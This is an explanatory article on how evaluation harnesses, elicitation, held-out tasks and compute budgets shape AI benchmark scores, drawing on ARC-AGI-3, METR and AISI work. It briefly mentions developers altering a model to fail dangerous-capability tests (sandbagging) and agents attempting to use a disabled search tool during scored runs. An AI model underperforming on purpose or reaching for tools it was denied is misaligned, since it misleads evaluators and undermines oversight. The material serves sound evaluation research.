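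Neither official harness rules out task-specific training. The technical report argues that training on imitation puzzles had already inflated scores on the two earlier ARC benchmarks, whether or not companies intended it. Scores on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private set rose from under 1% to 100% in less than eight months. Better general reasoning, training on games made to resemble the benchmark's, or both could explain the rise. The Foundation made the private games unlike the public ones so that such training would help less, but it can't see what a company's model has trained on.

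## How to design an evaluation that reveals human help

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each right for a different question. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, tells testers to decide why they are running an evaluation before they choose a benchmark. The answer affects how much help the model should get. An evaluation may support any of three claims:

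- The minimal-harness claim is about what a model does when people add as little as possible.
- The fixed-agent claim is about what one general agent, meaning a model together with its harness, does across many kinds of task when nobody adapts it to any of them.
- The best-preparation claim is about what a model can achieve when capable people prepare it as well as they can.

Suppose a model scores 20% with a bare prompt, 45% inside a general coding agent, and 90% after a team spends a month building a harness for the tasks. A researcher comparing models might want the 20% score, and a customer buying the coding agent might want the 45% score. A government that wants to know what criminals could do with the model needs the 90% score.

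Although the minimal-harness claim looks the simplest, it is hard to test fairly because no harness is neutral. The guide separates how answers are graded, which should be the same for every model, from how testers obtain them. Testers should hold the prompt constant if they want to know how models respond to it, but using a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model can do. Testing a bare model can also be a poor way to predict its behaviour inside a harness. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, find little support for assuming that a model's answers about hypothetical situations predict what it will do there.

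### Why tests for dangerous capabilities usually need the most help

In general game playing, the usual worry is that human help makes a program look better than it is. In tests for dangerous capabilities, underestimating the model is usually the more serious error. Suppose a model fails to break into a test network because the testers' harness deletes its notes, and the testers report that the risk is low. Somebody with a better harness can still use the model to break into networks.

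Testers therefore put work into elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives three reasons in its guidelines. People who steal a model, download it or work at the company that made it may be able to modify it. If a company releases a model widely, many users will try many different prompts and tools. And a developer might have altered the model to fail the test's tasks, which is harder to get away with if testers try to bring out its abilities.

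The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such tests. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques, such as giving a model a command line or internet access, choosing the best of several answers, or having several copies criticise each other's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as training with 5 to 20 times the computing power would. A test that leaves them out could therefore greatly underestimate a model.

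METR's procedure uses two sets of tasks. Testers improve the harness, and the model if they can, on a development set, and then measure performance on a separate test set. They sort the failures they see into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work for almost any task. For example, a bug may cut off part of the instructions, or the model may refuse to help.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical concept.
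- Trade-offs have an easy fix for the task at hand that might not help, or might do harm, on other tasks. A browsing tool may need extra code to read one particular website, for example.

Testers correct for spurious failures even during the final test, by rerunning the task or counting it as a success. They try to fix real failures only on the development set. METR lets them treat trade-offs as either spurious or real failures.

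The extra code for one website is task-specific engineering, and adding it during the final test would be cheating in a general game playing competition. Adding the code makes sense in a test of what a criminal could do, because the criminal could write the same code. But even the best-preparation claim does not cover every kind of help. METR recommends against training the model on solutions to the test tasks, since a model that has memorised them may be unable to solve similar tasks outside the test.

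Testers should still record how much help they gave, because it affects how many people could get the same result. Few criminals could reproduce a dangerous result that took five experts six months of work on the model's harness, but many could reproduce one that a teenager can get with a public coding agent. AISI uses elicitation experiments partly to estimate what different kinds of malicious actor could achieve, given their technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power.

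Elicitation may overfit too, the Network's guide warns, and METR treats a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a possible sign of this. METR said in 2024 that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by its own procedure, and described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

A model can also be dangerous when nobody is trying to misuse it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* distinguishes using elicitation to bound what a human adversary could get out of a model from using it to bound what the model might do if something it meets in ordinary use "unlocks" dangerous behaviour. A team that plays the part of a malicious user is testing for the first risk, and its failure to get a dangerous result is weaker evidence about the second.

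### What procedures add when the facts stay the same

Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested whether a harness can raise a score without giving the model any new facts about the task. The experiment used four agents, all built on Codex:

- Baseline tells the model to continue until it has finished.
- Stop-and-report differs only in that instruction. It tells the model to stop and report whenever it is unsure how to proceed. The report goes to a script, which offers no advice and replies with a reminder of the goal.
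- Scripted restarts is Stop-and-report with one addition: the script, instead of the model, restarts the level after a loss.
- The specialised agent, from Rodionov's earlier work on ARC-AGI-3, also restarts lost levels by script. It files what the model has seen by level and attempt, and requires the model to keep a written account of how the game works.

All four played the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. The table gives the average score, followed in brackets by the cost in millions of tokens, weighted roughly by price:

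| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | Scripted restarts | Specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% (9.4) | 34.9% (14.2) | 45.9% (42.2) | 53.2% (64.1) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% (16.1) | 52.4% (20.2) | 61.4% (45.5) | 71.1% (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% (16.3) | 77.3% (16.6) | 84.6% (18.4) | 92.2% (27.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.6% (15.3) | 91.0% (18.0) | 93.3% (18.9) | 97.9% (26.3) |

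Every agent received the same description of the games, which already explained when to restart, but having a script do the restarting still closed between 34% and 60% of the gap between Stop-and-report and the specialised agent. So a harness can provide valuable human help without giving any hints about the game, and a check for leaked answers would not have found that help.

Whether this help is less valuable to stronger models depends on how its value is measured. The specialised agent's lead over Stop-and-report shrank from 18 points with the weakest configuration to 7 with the strongest, but Stop-and-report was only 9 points short of 100% by then. As a share of the points still available, the lead grew from 28% to 76%. A benchmark on which models score close to the maximum is poorly suited to deciding which measure to use.

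The agents that scored higher also cost more. In the weakest configuration, the specialised agent cost almost seven times as much as Baseline. Rodionov acknowledges that the gains may come from better procedures, more computation or both. Success can also raise the cost, because an agent that reaches more levels has more to play. Each average comes from only two or three complete runs. The specialised agent also differs from the others in several ways at once, so we can't tell which of its procedures mattered, apart from the restarts.

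More preparation can lower an agent's score. In AGI Maze, a collection of labyrinths with keys, treasure, rivers and pits, Rodionov had agents solve seven tutorial mazes with open maps before the scored one. With GPT-5.5, the tutorials lowered the average score in all four comparisons, by 2 to 9 points. With Sol, they raised the score in three of four. Someone testing the best-preparation claim therefore has to try several kinds of preparation, because the most elaborate may not be the best.

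### Does the model matter more than the harness?

Rodionov's study used one family of agents and two models. Exgentic, a study by Bandel and colleagues, compares five agent designs and five models on six benchmarks. The researchers wrote adapters to connect each agent to each benchmark but did not adjust the agents to the tasks, so the study directly tests the fixed-agent claim. Because it tests several designs with several models, researchers can also compare how much of the variation in scores comes from the agent design and how much from the model.

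Rodionov reports that in Exgentic's comparison of closed models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in performance than the choice of agent design, although the design still made a difference for any given model. Agents commonly failed by stopping too early. How much each factor explained depends on which models and designs the study included. With five nearly identical models and five very different designs, the design would have explained more. The result therefore does not establish that agent design matters little in general.

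*Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) found that replacing the harness made no clear difference to models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Critics suspected that METR's simple harnesses understated models' abilities, so METR compared them with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had each optimised for their own models.

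METR's harness for Claude Opus 4.5 was ReAct, a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. For GPT-5 it was Triframe, in which copies of the model suggest several possible actions and other copies rate them. To see whether a difference between harnesses might be due to chance, METR repeatedly drew random samples from the results and recalculated the time horizon. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so if anything it did worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

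METR suggests that people normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the agent's work as it goes. With no user present, GPT-5 in Codex still ended many runs by offering to do more. All four harnesses also let a model act, see the result and continue, so METR was replacing one workable harness with another. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, Sol's score tripled when OpenAI restored memory that the official harness had removed. A model may gain a lot when a harness supplies something essential that was missing, and much less from further refinements, though Rodionov's specialised agent is an exception.

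Preliminary measurements also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe. If that holds up, testing both models in the same harness would have favoured one of them. A tester can reduce this problem by running every model in every harness and reporting all the results.

### Keeping preparation out of the score

Past game competitions suggest three ways to keep developers from preparing for the test. The simplest is to freeze the system before anyone reveals the tasks. The freeze should cover the model version, prompts, tools, settings and the rule for choosing among several attempts. A team can submit its software to the organisers or publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the files that lets anyone check later that nothing has changed. But a trivial bug can then ruin a result. As a compromise, METR's rule for spurious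 failures lets testers fix a bug if the fix would help on almost any task and they report it.

Freezing a system still lets developers prepare for the kind of task they expect. It is also hard to enforce when a company runs its model on its own computers, since outsiders can't see whether the model has changed. And it achieves little if the tasks are already public. Rodionov never adjusted Baseline to a particular game, but the ARC-AGI-3 games had been online for six months, so the models or their makers may have been exposed to them.

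Fresh private tasks deal with that problem. The claim being tested determines what the organisers need to hold back. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argues that a benchmark for a whole domain, such as web browsing, needs held-out tasks, while one for agents that can work in any domain needs held-out domains. A score on new websites would not show whether a browsing agent could also control a robot. At the time, only one of eight benchmarks for a whole domain had suitable held-out tasks, and neither of the two general-purpose benchmarks had held-out domains.

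New tasks take time to make. Ying and colleagues needed half an hour per game, so 100 games take about 50 hours. Collecting human scores for comparison required about 35 more hours of play. The tasks also become less private with use, because each test sends them to a company's servers. Scores may also fall only because the private tasks are harder, as in GVGAI. Ying and colleagues checked for this by comparing their ten public games with the full collection, and found similar difficulty and similar results for the models.

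Organisers who use public tasks have to restrict and monitor the agents instead. Rodionov turned off Codex's web search and restricted its internet access, but a second search tool remained available through another part of the program. Agents tried to use it in 15 of 8,424 runs. The attempts were spread over five complete rounds of testing, so Rodionov discarded all five.

Organisers can also disguise surface features, as they did in the Stanford competition and MineRL. Volz and Naujoks recommend including several versions of each game, for example with different colours, and reporting the average. Software can often make these changes automatically, so the safeguard takes little work. But a capable model may still recognise a disguised game, a limitation Rodionov notes of replacing games' public names with random ones.

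A lower score on a disguised game is also ambiguous. If the word "key" becomes "dax", a model can't use whatever it memorised about the game, but it also can't use the ordinary knowledge that keys open doors, which a person would be entitled to use. Testers can partly separate the two effects by comparing how people who have never played the game score on the original and disguised versions. If the disguise lowers their scores by 5 points and the model's by 40, the loss of ordinary meaning probably doesn't explain the model's whole drop.

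### Measuring the help that gets in

No barrier keeps out all human help, so an evaluation should also measure the help that remains. One way is to develop a harness on one set of games and test it unchanged on another. Rodionov developed the Stop-and-report instruction on ARC-AGI-3, where it added between 1.4 and 7.3 points. On AGI Maze, whose results played no part in choosing the instruction, its effect ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 5.2, with gains in seven of eight comparisons. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3. The instruction seems to help on both kinds of puzzle but has no clear effect on practical computer work.

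Testing a harness on new tasks requires a second task set and an interface that works for both sets. If the harness fails on the new tasks, testers have to find out whether its method was too narrow or it could not read a different file format. Success on both sets shows only that the human help built into the harness covers both, and they may have more in common than they appear to.

Testers can find out which part of a harness is responsible for a gain by removing parts one at a time, or by adding them one at a time, as Rodionov did with the scripted restarts. For a harness with five parts, removal takes six sets of runs, one with everything and one without each part. Removing parts one at a time can give misleading results when two parts do the same job. For example, if a harness stores the model's notes and also keeps a searchable log of the game, removing either might not lower the score,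 because the model can use the other, while removing both might lower it by 40 points. Testing every combination of the five parts would reveal this overlap, but it would take 32 sets of runs.

Equal compute prevents a team from winning by using more, but the right amount is hard to choose. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that tests with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate agents, especially those built on newer models. With more compute, success rates rose by up to 25% across seven benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. An equal budget can therefore hide a difference between models if it is too small. For example, an old model might score 30% and a new one 35% with 1 million tokens, but 32% and 60% with 20 million.

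A token budget can also be too large. AISI points out that testers may pay for tokens that don't improve the estimate. On AISI's narrower set of hacking tasks, recent models succeeded so often without a limit that nobody could calculate their time horizons. AISI therefore capped the models at 2.5 million tokens, and acknowledged that the cap and its simple harness artificially affected the estimates.

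It is better to report a curve of scores at different budgets than a single score. METR produced one from runs it already had, by counting a run as a failure if it had not finished within a given number of tokens. The method is imperfect, because METR told agents how many tokens they had left, and an agent told it has 8 million may work differently from one told it has 1 million. When the curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code did not clearly level off at 8 million tokens, METR ran the test again with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

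Equal compute during the test does not account for the work and compute that developers put in beforehand, so they have to disclose both. Volz and Naujoks ask for a record of the domain knowledge in a program, including its rules for judging positions, any numbers experts chose, and any strategies specific to the game. They also ask researchers to separate the computing power used in training from that used in play. For a language model's harness, a useful record would add how many hours people worked on it, which test tasks they had seen, how many versions they tried, and how many runs they left out. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says testers who improve their set-up step by step should document each change, the reason for it, and its effect on the results.

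Disclosure requires little computing power, but companies may not want competitors to read the details, and outsiders usually can't verify them. METR's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for instance, relied partly on what OpenAI told METR about the model's training and elicitation. METR's 2024 guidelines describe one way to check such statements. Testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and a second team then tries to do so. If the second team succeeds within a week, the declaration was wrong, even if the testers made it honestly.

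### A worked example

Suppose a team has built a harness for puzzle games while watching model A play ten of them. A tester now runs models A and B in a plain harness and in the team's tuned one. Each plays the ten known games and ten new ones that the team has never seen. The average scores, out of 100, are invented:

| | Known games, plain harness | Known games, tuned harness | Unseen games, plain harness | Unseen games, tuned harness |
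|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 80 | 38 | 50 |
| Model B | 55 | 75 | 52 | 70 |

If the team published only its scores on the known games in its own harness, A would appear to be the better model, by 80 to 75. The other columns give a different picture:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harness effect on known games | 80 − 40 = 40 | 75 − 55 = 20 |
| Harness effect on unseen games | 50 − 38 = 12 | 70 − 52 = 18 |
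| Loss on unseen games, tuned harness | 80 − 50 = 30 | 75 − 70 = 5 |
| Loss on unseen games, plain harness | 40 − 38 = 2 | 55 − 52 = 3 |
| Extra loss with the tuned harness | 30 − 2 = 28 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

The small losses with the plain harness suggest that the unseen games are only slightly harder. Subtracting these losses leaves 28 points that the tuned harness added to A's score on the known games but not on the unseen ones, which is an estimate of the task-specific engineering. The harness still added 12 points to A's score on the unseen games, so it also contains some general help. B kept nearly all of its gain from the harness on the unseen games, perhaps because the team had fitted the harness to A's particular mistakes.

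With only ten games, these estimates are rough. If the scores in each column vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of each average is 30 / √10, or about 9.5 points. The standard error measures how far an average is likely to be off by chance. A range of two standard errors on either side covers most of the chance variation, so A's average of 50 on the unseen games is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 31 to 69.

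The loss from known to unseen games is the difference between two averages from different games, so its standard error combines the errors of both and is √(9.5<sup>2</sup> + 9.5<sup>2</sup>), or about 13.4. Allowing two standard errors either way, A's loss of 30 points could be from 3 to 57, and B's loss of 5 could be anything from a loss of 32 to a gain of 22. The tester can't be confident from these figures alone that A lost more than B.

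The harness effect is easier to measure, because the tester can compare the two harnesses on the same games. A hard game lowers the score in both, so the difference between them varies less than the scores do. If the differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of A's harness effect is 15 / √10, or about 4.7. The 12-point effect on unseen games then has a range of about 3 to 21. If the tester had used different games for each harness, the range would have been −15 to 39, which is too wide to show whether the harness helped. The extra loss of 28 points, which is also the difference between A's two harness effects, has a standard error of about 6.7 and a range of 15 to 41.

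More games would narrow all these ranges. It takes 40 games to halve the standard error of an average score, and 100 to bring it down to 3 points. Playing the same ten games a hundred times would average out the luck within each game, but not the luck of which ten games the tester chose.

Which column to use depends on the claim. For the minimal-harness claim, B scores higher than A in the plain harness on both sets of games, though ten games are too few to be sure of this. For the fixed-agent claim, the best evidence here is the scores on the unseen games in the tuned harness, but those games are all puzzles, so the scores show nothing about other kinds of task. For the best-preparation claim, A's 50 on the unseen games is not an upper limit, because nobody has yet prepared for those games. The team's work raised A's score by 40 points on the games it knew. In a test of a dangerous capability,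 the tester should expect that someone who spent as long on the new games might raise A's score from 38 to nearly 80.
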